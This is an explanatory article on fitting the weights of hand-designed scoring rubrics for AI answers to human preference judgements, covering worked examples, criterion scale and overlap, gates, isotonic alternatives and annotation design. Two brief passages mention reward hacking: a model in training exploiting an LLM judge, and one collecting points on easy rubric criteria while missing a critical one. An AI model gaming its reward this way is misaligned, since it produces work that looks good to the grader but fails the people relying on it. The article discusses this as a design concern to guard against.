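# Fitting hand-designed scoring weights to human preference judgements

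## What it means to fit scoring weights

A scoring function is a formula that turns an output's scores on several criteria into one total. People design the formula, and most often they make it a weighted sum:

S(x) = Σ w_k s_k(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + w_K s_K(x)

Here x is the output being evaluated, such as an answer from a large language model (LLM). A criterion is one property of the output, such as accuracy or clarity, and s_k(x) is the output's score on criterion k, given by a rule, a person or another model. The weight w_k sets how much criterion k counts in the total. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change how the outputs rank, so designers usually scale the weights to add up to one.

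The same kinds of data exist outside AI. A hotel guest rates the rooms and the location, then the stay as a whole. A reviewer at an academic conference rates a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, then recommends a decision. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) ask how people in both cases get from the criterion scores to the overall score. Fitting weights is one way to answer this question.

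Fitting weights requires overall judgements, in which annotators rate whole outputs, rank them or choose between two. A choice yields a preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same request and a label marking the one annotators preferred. The annotator pool is the particular group of people who judge. In *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), the pool was 203 travel experts, who compared 1,468 pairs of travel itineraries, with three experts judging each pair. Weights fitted to those choices describe what these experts prefer in an itinerary, which may differ from what travellers prefer.

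### Where weights come from

The simplest source of weights is the designer's own opinion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had an LLM write a checklist for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science and label every item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The researchers then gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 by hand. They concede that such weights are hard to tune and leave learned weights to future work. Other designers give a reason for their numbers. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents summarise clinical evidence, deducts six points for one fabricated citation, deliberately more than the five points an agent earns for getting both the direction and the estimate right. The rubric writers for *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, give each item up to ten points according to its clinical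 and informational importance.

Designers use numbers like these to express how important each criterion is, and they can get them wrong. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with votes on which criteria were essential, cast by five expert personas played by the language model GPT-5.5. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the less essential criteria tended to have the heavier weights. Because a model cast the votes, this count may reflect disagreement between the experts and the model as much as the experts' mistakes.

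A designer can also ask other people how important each criterion is and use their replies as weights. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask an LLM instead. The LLM reads the request and the list of criteria and compares the criteria two at a time, without seeing any answers or overall judgements. An algorithm then converts the comparisons into weights. On six benchmarks of preference pairs, scoring with these weights picked the preferred answer 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than scoring with equal weights. The researchers chose two of the method's settings separately for each benchmark, which probably overstates the gain a little.

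The remaining approach is to fit the weights, which means collecting overall judgements and looking for weights under which the total scores rank the outputs as the annotators did. Annotators are not asked how important each criterion is. A toy example shows how this works.

### Six choices and one weight

Suppose every answer has an accuracy score and a clarity score on the same scale. Let w be the weight on accuracy and 1 − w the weight on clarity, with w between 0 and 1. Annotators compare two answers to each of six requests. For each pair, the table gives the preferred answer's scores minus the rejected answer's scores.

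| Pair | Accuracy difference | Clarity difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | −3 |

The scoring function reproduces a choice when the preferred answer gets the higher total, which happens when

w × (accuracy difference) + (1 − w) × (clarity difference) > 0.

For pair 1 the condition is 3w − (1 − w) > 0, or 4w > 1, so any w above 1/4 reproduces the choice. The annotators gave up one point of clarity for three points of accuracy, which is sensible unless clarity counts at least three times as much as accuracy. For pair 2 the condition is −w + 2(1 − w) > 0, or 3w < 2, so w must be below 2/3. The two choices together restrict w to between 1/4 and 2/3. Equal weighting, w = 1/2, falls in this range, so these two choices alone give no reason to fit the weights.

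Pair 4 does not constrain w, because its condition, 2w + (1 − w) > 0, simplifies to w + 1 > 0, which holds for every permitted w. The preferred answer was better on both criteria, so the annotators' choice doesn't show how much clarity they would trade for a given gain in accuracy. Only pairs that involve a trade-off constrain the weights, so almost any weights would appear to fit a data set full of pairs like this one.

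Pair 3 is pair 2 with the signs reversed. The annotators made opposite choices about the same trade-off, so no single w can reproduce both, and the fitted w has to be a compromise.

Real scoring functions work the same way but have more criteria. *EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui et al., 2026) scores e-commerce texts on up to 37 criteria and fits the weights to the choices of people who work in retail. An example compares two gift recommendations, one for chocolates and one for red roses, for a customer who likes chocolate and is shopping near Valentine's Day. Each text is stronger on a different criterion. The text that people preferred scores 7.00 under the fitted weights, against 6.40 for the other, but does not come first under equal weights.

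### Stated importance and inferred weights

Fitting is useful because people can't reliably report their own weights. Psychologists have studied this for decades under the name of policy capturing, in which they estimate weights from a person's repeated judgements and compare them with the weights the person reports. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reviews research in which the two overlap only partly, then presents a large comparison of its own on AI answers.

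Their data come from PRISM, a public data set in which 1,396 participants first rated how much attributes such as factuality, creativity and safety mattered to them. The participants then held conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and rated each answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 rated answers from 21 models. The researchers built a text measure for each of seven attributes. For factuality they counted numbers and capitalised words per hundred words, and for safety they counted cautionary phrases. They then asked whether people who had called an attribute important gave its text measure more weight.

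On average, participants who said in the survey that they cared more about an attribute did not give detectably more weight to its text measure. The weight rose by 0.09 rating points for each standard deviation of stated preference (p = 0.30). Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had never mentioned it. Answers one standard deviation longer got 5.56 more points.

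People who said they cared about an attribute did give higher ratings to models with a reputation for it. Chen and colleagues found this when they measured each attribute by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer, which raised the average to 0.93 points. Perceptions averaged over many raters are less noisy than word counts, and models that did well on one attribute tended to do well on all of them. When the researchers removed each model's general reputation for quality, a smaller link (0.29) remained. Most of the text measures were barely related to the perceptions they stood for.

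When people state a weight, they have a quality in mind, but the formula needs a weight for a computed score. If "factual" in the formula is really a count of numerals, a sincere report that facts matter most can't be used to set its weight. Fitting avoids this mismatch because it works directly on the computed scores. However, a fitted weight also absorbs the effects of whatever correlates with its score. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual, so a function without a length criterion may well credit factuality with some of the effect of length.

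Asking in more concrete terms helps somewhat. Participants who had requested shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. But the researchers tried four ways of adding the stated priorities to a model fitted on everyone's ratings, and none detectably improved its predictions of which answers people would rank higher.

### The contrast with neural reward models

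Most preference data in AI is used to train neural reward models, which are networks that take a request and an answer and return a single number. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compares this design with hand-designed scoring. Training a neural reward model adjusts the whole network until preferred answers get higher numbers than rejected ones, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference between the two answers' scores. A hand-designed score has the form w·φ(q, y), where φ is a list of criterion scores for answer y to request q, and only the weights w need fitting.

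A typical neural reward model also ends in a weighted sum. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the last step as multiplying the network's final internal state by a set of learned weights. That state is a long list of numbers produced by training, and no one decided beforehand what any of them should stand for, whereas a hand-designed function applies its weights to a short list of named properties.

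In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate how much a list of named criteria leaves out. They gathered 42 prediction tasks from real decisions, such as which papers a conference accepted and which stories readers voted up. For each task, they trained one model on the text and another on only the scores for named criteria, then measured how far each beat chance. The criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61 to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

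One of the study's tasks was predicting upvotes on Reddit stories. The measure is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one, so 0.5 is chance. The text-trained model reached 0.792. The criteria model rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144, and the researchers projected that it would reach 0.668 with an unlimited number. That projected improvement over chance is 57% of the text-trained model's. More flexible ways of combining the criteria, including decision trees and small neural networks, did not close the gap, so better weights would not have closed it either. The criteria came from automated searches for whatever predicted the outcome, so a list written by a few designers would presumably capture less.

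In return, designers get a function they can read and correct. Kitch and Shah attribute the weighted sum's popularity to the fact that people can see what matters by looking at the weights, and that it needs only a modest amount of data, though they also doubt that people's preferences are generally that simple.

### From hand-tuning to training

The idea predates today's language models. *Training and Scaling Preference Functions for Disambiguation* (Alshawi and Carter, 1994) describes a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Many sentences allow several analyses. In "Do I get dinner on this flight?", the phrase "on this flight" can belong to "get" or to "dinner". The parser scored each analysis with twenty functions, each measuring one property, and ranked the analyses by a weighted sum of the scores. After weighting, three functions together scored the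 "dinner" analysis about 8 points higher. A fourth, which measured how often words of these kinds occur together in that relation, scored the "get" analysis about 21 points higher, so the parser ranked "get" first.

The researchers first set the weights by introspection and revised them whenever the rankings looked wrong. This worked until further adjustments began to do as much harm as good. The work was most laborious for people who did not know how each function computed its score. A useless or plainly mistaken function could go unnoticed as long as its weight was low. The most serious problem was probably that the right weights seemed to vary by subject area, so the researchers had to start over for each new application.

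So they trained the weights instead. They assembled 4,092 sentences about air travel, each with a structure that a person had approved, and rated every analysis by how well it matched that structure. They then subtracted the scores of the best analysis of each sentence from the scores of every analysis of that sentence, so that only differences between rivals counted, much as in the six pairs above. Least-squares regression gave a first set of weights. Hill-climbing then changed one weight at a time, always making the change that added the most correct choices.

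The second step, hill-climbing, mattered because the weights that best predict match scores are not always the best for choosing the right analysis. For example, one function counted time expressions that modify the sentence, to help with phrases like "Atlanta to Boston Tuesday". Least squares gave it a negative weight because, across all analyses, those with high counts tended to be poor. But the function helped to choose among analyses that were nearly right, and hill-climbing made its weight positive.

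On sentences not used in training, hand-tuned weights chose correctly 90.8% of the time, least squares 93.9% and hill-climbing 94.3%. Weights that let every function contribute equally reached 86.7%. Skilled tuning therefore gained about four points over equal contributions, and training nearly doubled that gain. The task was easier than most because each sentence had an approved structure to match, so the correct choice didn't depend on anyone's taste. Alshawi and Carter credit speech researchers with a similar, earlier scheme from 1991.

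### Evaluation and training reward

Fitted scoring functions are now used for two purposes, evaluation and reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues fix their weights once and then use them to compare 15 LLM configurations, and they can still use the separate criterion scores to explain why one configuration beats another. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each output, and training adjusts the model so that its outputs earn higher rewards. The weighted sum can serve directly as that reward, as Shan and Shao (2026) explain in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

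Qu and colleagues use their travel score both to evaluate plans and to train a model. The formula combines 13 plan-quality weights fitted to experts' choices with penalties that the designers set by hand for plans that break basic rules. For training, they reduced the score to the criteria that fixed rules can check. They dropped the criteria that an LLM scores because a model under training might learn to exploit an LLM judge.

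## Choosing the criteria and the form of the function

Fitting adjusts only the weights, so designers must first choose the criteria, the scale for each, and the formula that combines the scores. Two answers with the same score on every criterion get the same total under any weights, so a function with no criterion for tone cannot score the kinder of two otherwise equal answers higher.

### Missing and overlapping criteria

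Lists of criteria tend to leave out a lot. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write criteria for 1,500 requests that already had criteria written by experts. Lists written in a single pass covered 52% of the experts' criteria according to one LLM judge and 42% according to another. Starting from broad headings and splitting them into finer ones raised the figures only to 57% and 44%.

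The researchers also held the criteria and their scores fixed and compared four ways of weighting and combining them. Accuracy on preference pairs stayed between 72.2% and 73.2% with one judge and between 71.3% and 73.3% with the other. They did not fit any of these weights to preferences, so fitted weights might do better. But the result gives little reason to expect that a more sophisticated formula will make up for an incomplete list of criteria.

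The opposite mistake is to count one property twice. Suppose a function has criteria for accuracy, use of sources and clarity, all rescaled to have a variance of 1. Accuracy and use of sources have a correlation of 0.8, because careful answers tend to do well on both, and neither correlates with clarity. The variance of a weighted sum is

Var(Σ w_k s_k) = Σ w_k² Var(s_k) + Σ_{j≠k} w_j w_k Cov(s_j, s_k).

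With all three weights at 1, the variance of the total is 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6, where 0.8 is the covariance between accuracy and use of sources. These two criteria each account for 1.8 of the 4.6, and clarity accounts for 1. The overlapping pair therefore has 78% of the influence on the total, whereas a designer might have expected two thirds from equal weights.

In *Purely analytic composites*, Beauducel and Kock (2026) use this formula to show that, contrary to common belief, rescaled criteria with equal weights need not contribute equally. In their simulation with five criteria, doubling the weights on two should have made each of those two share four times as much variance with the total as each of the others did. This happened when the correlations among the criteria were all similar, but not when they varied. To correct for this, they multiply the intended weights by the inverse of the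 correlation matrix. In the example above, this lowers the weights on accuracy and use of sources to 0.56 each and leaves clarity at 1, so that all three correlate equally with the total. A designer who regards accuracy and sourcing as separate merits that happen to go together may prefer to keep the original weights.

Fitting solves part of this problem, because it can lower the combined weight on an overlapping pair if annotators care less about it. It can't reliably divide that weight between two criteria that are nearly copies of each other. Moving weight from one to the other hardly changes any total, so the data contain almost no information about the right division. If the fit gives accuracy a large weight and use of sources a weight near zero, annotators may still care about sources.

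### Why a weight depends on its scale

A weight can't be interpreted without knowing how widely scores on its criterion vary. Suppose that, across a set of answers, accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and clarity scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The table shows how much the total score changes when an answer improves by one standard deviation on either criterion.

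| Weight on accuracy | Weight on clarity | Effect of accuracy | Effect of clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

If accuracy scores have four times the standard deviation of clarity scores, equal weights make accuracy four times as influential as clarity. If the two are also uncorrelated, accuracy accounts for 94% of the variance of the total. Clarity needs four times the weight of accuracy to have the same effect. The equal-weights baseline therefore puts every criterion on a common scale first, usually by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

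The spread also depends on which outputs are in the set. If the next set of answers comes from models that are all about equally accurate, the standard deviation of accuracy might fall from 2 to 0.5. With the same weight, a difference of one standard deviation in accuracy would then change the score by a quarter as much.

Well-known indices have both problems. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) examined six, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. It compared each variable's declared weight with its actual influence on the index, measured by a statistic called the correlation ratio. The two often differed greatly. In many cases, correlations among the variables meant that no set of non-negative weights could have produced the importance the developers had declared.

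LLM judges complicate the choice of scale further. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Mistral-7B answer yes or no to whether an answer met each criterion. The score was the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". For each criterion, the researchers measured the gap between the average scores of answers that truly met it and answers that did not. Across criteria, the gap averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion's effective weight is its nominal weight times this gap, so criteria with equal nominal weights had quite unequal effects.

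Rescaling the scores to make every gap the same worsened the ranking when Fan and colleagues tried it, even though they used the true labels, which a designer would not normally have. The share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one data set and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because dividing by a small gap also magnifies the noise in that criterion. Their own method leaves the gaps unequal and caps how far any one criterion can separate two answers. The correct order in this experiment was the order by number of criteria met, so the result concerns how scores are combined and has no direct bearing on human preferences.

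### Gates for fatal faults

A weighted sum lets high scores on some criteria make up for a low score on another, even if the low score reflects a serious fault. Suppose a function for medical answers gives a weight of 0.4 to dose safety, 0.3 to completeness and 0.3 to clarity, with each criterion scored from 0 to 1. An answer that recommends a dangerous dose but is otherwise perfect gets 0.60. An answer with a safe dose that scores only 0.3 on the other two criteria gets 0.58 and ranks below it.

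If dose safety is scored pass or fail, giving it a weight larger than all the other weights combined ensures that every safe answer outranks every dangerous one. The six-point deduction for a fabricated citation in *EvidenceAgentBench* works in a similar way. But for a criterion with many levels, such as accuracy, a weight that large would also let a trivial difference between two acceptable answers outweigh large differences on all the other criteria.

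A gate avoids this by rejecting any output that fails a set condition and leaving the rest to the ordinary weights. *CARE* (2026) has perhaps the simplest formula, in which r is the weighted score and each check c_i is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

gated score = r × c₁ × c₂ × … × c_n.

In a pass/fail gate, one failed check sets the whole score to zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a gate for criteria with more than two levels. The score becomes zero if any essential criterion falls below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly satisfied (at least 0.5 but below 1). A second gate covers faults such as repetition loops and mixed languages. *RUBAS* (2026), which concerns the safety of AI agents, applies a narrower penalty. An agent that breaks a strict rule gets a penalty score on that rule's dimension, and the other dimensions count as usual.

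A designer can also give an output credit for a group of criteria only if it meets all of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) discusses this option because a model in training can learn to collect points on easy criteria while missing a critical one. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses a related weakness of plain sums, which ignore dependencies between criteria. Credit for explaining a diagnosis well, for instance, means little if the diagnosis is wrong. The proposed method builds a graph of these dependencies and uses it to adjust the criterion scores before adding them up.

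Gates also have drawbacks. If a gate sets the score to zero, all rejected outputs tie, so the score no longer distinguishes a nearly acceptable output from a very bad one. False alarms also add up across checks. If a function has ten independent checks and each wrongly fails 2% of good outputs, about 18% of good outputs will get zero. Gates therefore work best for faults that a check can detect reliably. Designers usually set gates by hand, as Qu and colleagues did for their travel score.

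### How people say they decide

Even when no option has a fatal fault, people may not judge by adding up merits. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each participant compared three pairs of patients and explained their choices. Ten participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

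Some participants considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many. Several counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. One participant first compared the years of life a transplant would add, and considered dependants only if the two patients were close. Two said that child dependants mattered only if the children or the patient were young.

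A weighted sum can handle some of these rules. If it matters only whether someone has dependants, designers can score that criterion as 1 or 0. The rule about young dependants is an interaction, meaning that the importance of one criterion depends on the level of another, so designers can't express it by rescoring the criteria one at a time.

The interviews also gave some support to the weighted sum. Four participants added up points for each patient, and many chose "assign weights and compare the totals" as the description closest to their own method, though they could give only relative weights, not precise numbers. This evidence concerns how people explain their choices, which may differ from how they make them, just as stated importance differs from inferred weights. Deciding who gets a kidney is also very different from deciding which of two emails reads better.

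### Assuming only that better scores do not hurt

Kitch and Shah cite these interviews as one reason to doubt the weighted sum, and they replace it with a much weaker assumption. If one output scores at least as high as another on every criterion, its overall score must be at least as high. Functions with this property are called isotonic, and they can include thresholds, gates and interactions. The assumption excludes criteria on which more can be worse, such as length, unless designers rescore them, for example as closeness to a target.

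The table gives a small example of what a weighted sum can miss. It lists an evaluator's totals for answers scored from 1 to 3 on both accuracy and clarity.

| | Clarity 1 | Clarity 2 | Clarity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Accuracy 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Accuracy 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The totals rise along every row and down every column, so the function is isotonic, but no weighted sum can reproduce their order. In a weighted sum, a given step up in accuracy adds the same amount at every level of clarity. At clarity 2, going from accuracy 1 to 2 raises the total from 2 to 5. At clarity 1, going from accuracy 2 to 3 raises it from 3 to 4, which is within that range. A weighted sum that kept this order would therefore have to add more for the step from 1 to 2 than for the step from 2 to 3. But at clarity 3, the step from 1 to 2 only raises the total from 6 to 7, which is within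 the range from 5 to 8 that the step from 2 to 3 covers at clarity 2. The step from 2 to 3 would then have to add more. Rescoring each criterion or stretching the final total doesn't remove the contradiction.

Kitch and Shah repeat patterns like this over finer scales to prove that, for some isotonic preferences, even the best additive function misorders outputs at a rate of the same order as guessing. They prove a similar result for predicting the totals themselves, and it holds even for a broad family of functions with interaction terms.

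"Of the same order" allows for a constant factor, and the factor here is large. The construction in the ranking proof guarantees an error on only about one in 81 pairs of score combinations, whereas guessing would get one in two wrong. The worst-case error may be much higher than one in 81. The proofs establish that some preferences leave an error that no amount of data will remove, but not that a typical evaluator has such preferences.

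A more worrying result for anyone interpreting the weights is that a linear fit can reverse the apparent importance of two criteria. Suppose accuracy and clarity are each present (1) or absent (0). To the evaluator, accuracy alone is worth 0.25, clarity alone is worth nothing, and the two together are worth 1. Suppose also that the data contain no answers that are clear but inaccurate. Least squares then gives accuracy a weight of 0.25 and clarity a weight of 0.75, so that the two add up to 1. Clarity appears three times as important as accuracy, although the evaluator gives it no value on its own.

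The fit is perfect on the data, so the designer could not detect the problem from the errors. If the data had equal numbers of accurate answers, clear answers and answers with both qualities, the same calculation would give weights of 0.50 for accuracy and 0.25 for clarity. When the weighted sum is the wrong form, the fitted weights depend on the mix of outputs that annotators saw.

### Letting the data choose between the two forms

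Kitch and Shah's algorithm fits an isotonic function while penalising its distance from a weighted sum. It looks for an isotonic function f and a linear function g with non-negative weights that together minimise

average of (f(x) − y)² + λ × average of (f(x) − g(x))².

Here x is an output's list of criterion scores and y is the overall rating. The first average runs over the ratings and the second over the different combinations of scores in the data. With λ at zero, f can take any isotonic shape. As λ grows, f moves closer to a weighted sum, and at infinity it becomes one. The researchers fit f on three quarters of the data for each of 20 values of λ, keep the value whose fit best predicts the remaining quarter, then refit f on all the data.

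They prove that if the true preferences are linear, the algorithm does at most a constant factor worse than linear regression. If the preferences are only isotonic, the error still shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, but slowly. Their bound on the error falls roughly as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of ratings and d the number of criteria. Halving the bound takes about four times as much data with two criteria and 64 times as much with six. With the 37 criteria in *EcomWriteBench*, it would take over a hundred billion times as much.

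In simulations with two criteria, the algorithm's advantage over linear regression depended on how far preferences were from linear and on the amount of data. For a simulated evaluator whose total was determined by the lowest weighted score, linear regression's error in estimating preferences was about 1.2 times the algorithm's with 50 ratings and over 13 times with 1,000.

Real ratings are much noisier. Kitch and Shah used 332,349 Tripadvisor hotel reviews from 2019, in which guests rated six criteria and the whole stay from one to five stars. Linear regression predicted the overall rating with a mean squared error of 0.245, and the algorithm lowered this to 0.217. The typical error fell from about 0.49 to 0.47 stars. Kitch and Shah estimate that 0.204 of the original mean squared error was noise that no isotonic function could have removed. The algorithm eliminated 69% of the remaining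 0.041.

So the algorithm learned the guests' collective preferences much better but predicted individual ratings only slightly better. Kitch and Shah say that linear regression may be enough for prediction from noisy data. They see more benefit in the algorithm for understanding preferences or applying the learned function elsewhere, for example to rank papers. The function had a shape that a weighted sum would not capture. With the other criteria at three stars, raising service from one star to two made a large difference, while raising it from four to five made almost none.

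The evidence from conference reviews is mixed. Kitch and Shah analysed reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which uses three criteria. For 2023 to 2025, the algorithm reduced prediction error by 1.8% to 4.5%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. With 75,859 reviews from 2026, the procedure selected λ = 0, the most flexible setting, and a purely linear function had the highest error on held-out data. An extra point on one criterion added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the other two criteria were at 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were at 3 or 4.

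In a separate analysis of the 2024 reviews, Kitch and Shah varied one criterion while holding the others fixed, and the curves for human reviewers looked close to straight lines. The two findings are compatible, since a line can be straight and still have a slope that depends on the other criteria. Plotting each criterion by itself is therefore a poor test for interactions. Some of the remaining noise also comes from reviewers who combine the same scores in different ways.

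### Flexible functions for AI answers

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) compares simple and flexible functions for predicting an AI answer's overall rating from its scores on individual criteria. Ten LLM judges each scored 2,000 answers on one criterion, such as truthfulness or conciseness. The researchers then measured R², the share of the variance in overall ratings that each method explained.

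| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Mean of the ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Sum of ten fitted curves | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

The flexible functions did better than the linear regression, but the regression was a weak baseline. As Sprejer and colleagues describe it, its only input was either the judges' mean or the best single judge's score, not the ten separate scores. A regression on one number can only stretch and shift it, so this one would rank the answers in the same order as that input does. The comparison therefore lacks the method that matters most here, a weighted sum with ten fitted weights. Some of the gain from 0.544 to 0.578 may come from unequal weights and some from curvature. Interactions between scores seem to have added very little, because the neural network, which can represent them, differs by only 0.003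 from the sum of curves, which can't.

No person supplied the ratings either. An LLM played 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and the researchers used one randomly chosen persona's rating for each answer. When they averaged the ratings of all 14 personas instead, R² for the sum of curves rose from 0.575 to 0.695, a bigger improvement than they got by replacing the plain mean with a neural network. As with the hotel ratings, noise in the overall judgements mattered more than the form of the function.

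### What the linear form offers

A weighted sum of six criteria, each scored on five levels, needs only six weights and a constant, while an isotonic function must assign a value to each of the 15,625 possible combinations of scores. Most projects that collect human judgements have at most a few thousand, which is enough to estimate the weights but leaves most of the combinations without any judgements.

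People can also interpret the weights directly if they know the spread of each criterion, but they need extra tools to interpret flexible functions. For the 2026 conference reviews, Kitch and Shah calculated Shapley values, which average how much a criterion improves prediction across every combination of the other criteria. A paper's contribution accounted for 47% of the predictive power. If the linear form is right, an author can use the weight to see what one more point for contribution would do for a particular paper, but can't learn this from a Shapley value.

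That condition is easy to forget because the weights are just as readable when it fails. Keswani and colleagues point out that a model people can interpret need not match the way people decide. Kitch and Shah cite a survey of 83 papers that relied on linear models, only 15 of which directly checked that a linear form was appropriate. With enough data, a simple check is to fit a weighted sum and a flexible function to the same judgements and compare their errors on held-out data. If the flexible function has clearly lower error, designers can often keep the weighted sum and add what it lacks as a new criterion, such as a yes-or-no score for passing a threshold or the product of two criteria that interact.

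## Collecting the judgements to fit to

Once designers have settled the criteria and the formula, they need to collect overall judgements. They have to decide what to ask annotators, what to show them, which outputs to compare, and what to do when annotators disagree. These choices affect the weights.

### Ratings, choices and rankings

A rating gives the fitting procedure a number to predict and lets designers compare outputs for different requests. But people use scales differently. If one annotator rates two answers 4 and 5 and another rates the same answers 2 and 3, they agree on the order and the gap, yet a regression on the raw ratings has to account for a two-point difference between the annotators that has nothing to do with the answers. Subtracting each annotator's average from their ratings removes this difference, as long as the annotators rated similar outputs.

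Choices between two outputs avoid this problem, but each gives only an inequality, like those in the six-pair example. A ranking of n outputs gives n(n − 1)/2 preference pairs, but these carry less information than the same number of separate choices. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A above C follows, and misreading B can corrupt two pairs at once.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had experts rate 150 Chinese paintings on five aesthetic qualities from 1 to 5, then compare the paintings two at a time. There were five experts for each of three kinds of painting. Their rankings agreed more closely when derived from choices, with a Kendall's W (which is 1 when all rankings are identical) of 0.795, against 0.697 for ratings. The choices took far more work, with 45,900 comparisons against 3,750 ratings, but rankings from choices still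 agreed more closely when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

Choices alone don't determine where items fall on a rating scale. When Zhao and colleagues converted choices into scores by two standard methods, the two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.282 points on the five-point scale. Using paintings with closely matching ratings as fixed points reduced the average difference to 0.157. Designers who only want to rank answers to the same request don't need the scale, so choices are usually enough for fitting weights. If a total of 7 should mean the same thing for every request, designers need some ratings as well.

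### Ties, bad pairs and strength of preference

If annotators can declare a tie, each tie is evidence that the two totals should be close. The basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow ties, so designers must drop them, count each as half a win for each output, or use an extended model that includes them, as Zhao and colleagues did in one of their two methods. If annotators must choose, those who are indifferent will pick more or less at random. This adds noise but should not favour any criterion, provided the designers randomise which output appears on the left.

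A choice between two bad answers looks the same in the data as a choice between two good ones. Some forms therefore offer a "both are bad" button. Recording that response as a tie can distort the fit, because one answer may be much worse than the other. It is safer to have raters choose anyway, then ask them whether either answer is acceptable. The second question also helps designers decide where to set a gate.

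For *WORLDJEN*, a benchmark for video generators, Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) collected 2,696 votes from seven annotators on 750 pairs. They allowed no ties, but asked whether the preferred video was slightly, clearly or much better. When fitting the weights, they counted these answers as 1, 2 and 3 votes. They argue that this does not down-weight any annotator overall, because the weighting applies to individual comparisons.

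The annotators used the labels very differently. One of the paper's authors and a mathematician both judged all 750 pairs, but the author chose "much better" in 56.5% of comparisons and the mathematician in 5.2%. The author's votes counted 2.39 each on average and the mathematician's 1.72, so the author had about 39% more influence on the fitted weights. Dividing each annotator's confidence values by that annotator's own average would have prevented this.

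### Separating the verdict from the criterion scores

The hotel guests and conference reviewers in Kitch and Shah's data gave both the criterion scores and the overall score. This risks a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences ratings on specific dimensions (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026). LLMs are prone to a similar effect. In the same study, telling an LLM that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted its annotations by 12 to 13 percentage points.

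A halo can distort weights without leaving any sign in the data. Suppose a reviewer's true weights are 0.8 for accuracy (a) and 0.2 for clarity (c), so the verdict is y = 0.8a + 0.2c. The reviewer scores accuracy honestly but records a clarity score halfway between the honest one and the verdict:

c′ = 0.5c + 0.5y = 0.4a + 0.6c.

Solving for c and substituting gives

y = 0.67a + 0.33c′.

The weight on clarity has risen from 0.20 to 0.33, and the fit is still perfect. The error matters when designers apply this weight to clarity scores that the reviewer's verdict has not affected, such as those from an LLM judge. If the verdict had pulled both criterion scores halfway towards itself, the weights would have been correct. But the two scores would have been more alike, so their separate weights would have been harder to estimate from noisy data.

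Scoring the criteria first can also contaminate the verdict. Annotators who have just filled in six criterion scores may average them to reach a verdict. The fitted weights then reflect this averaging, and the verdict ignores any quality missing from the list. Asking for the verdict first avoids this but makes a halo effect more likely. Question order does affect LLM raters, at least. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), reversing the question order in a hate-speech survey made most of the models less likely to give high ratings.

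The cleanest arrangement is to get the criterion scores from rules, LLM judges or a second group of people, and to hide those scores from the annotators who give the verdicts.

### Choosing pairs that involve a trade-off

Uninformative pairs, in which one output is better on every criterion, can be common. If scores on two criteria are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, one output will be better on both in about 80% of randomly chosen pairs. Designers who score the outputs before collecting judgements can look for the other 20%.

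They can also choose which trade-offs to ask about. In the six-pair example, the first two choices limited the weight on accuracy to between 1/4 and 2/3. Suppose the next pair has an accuracy difference of 6 and a clarity difference of −5. Annotators should prefer the more accurate answer only if the weight on accuracy is above 5/11, or about 0.45, so their choice cuts the remaining range almost in half. Real annotators are inconsistent, so it takes several such pairs to be confident of the result.

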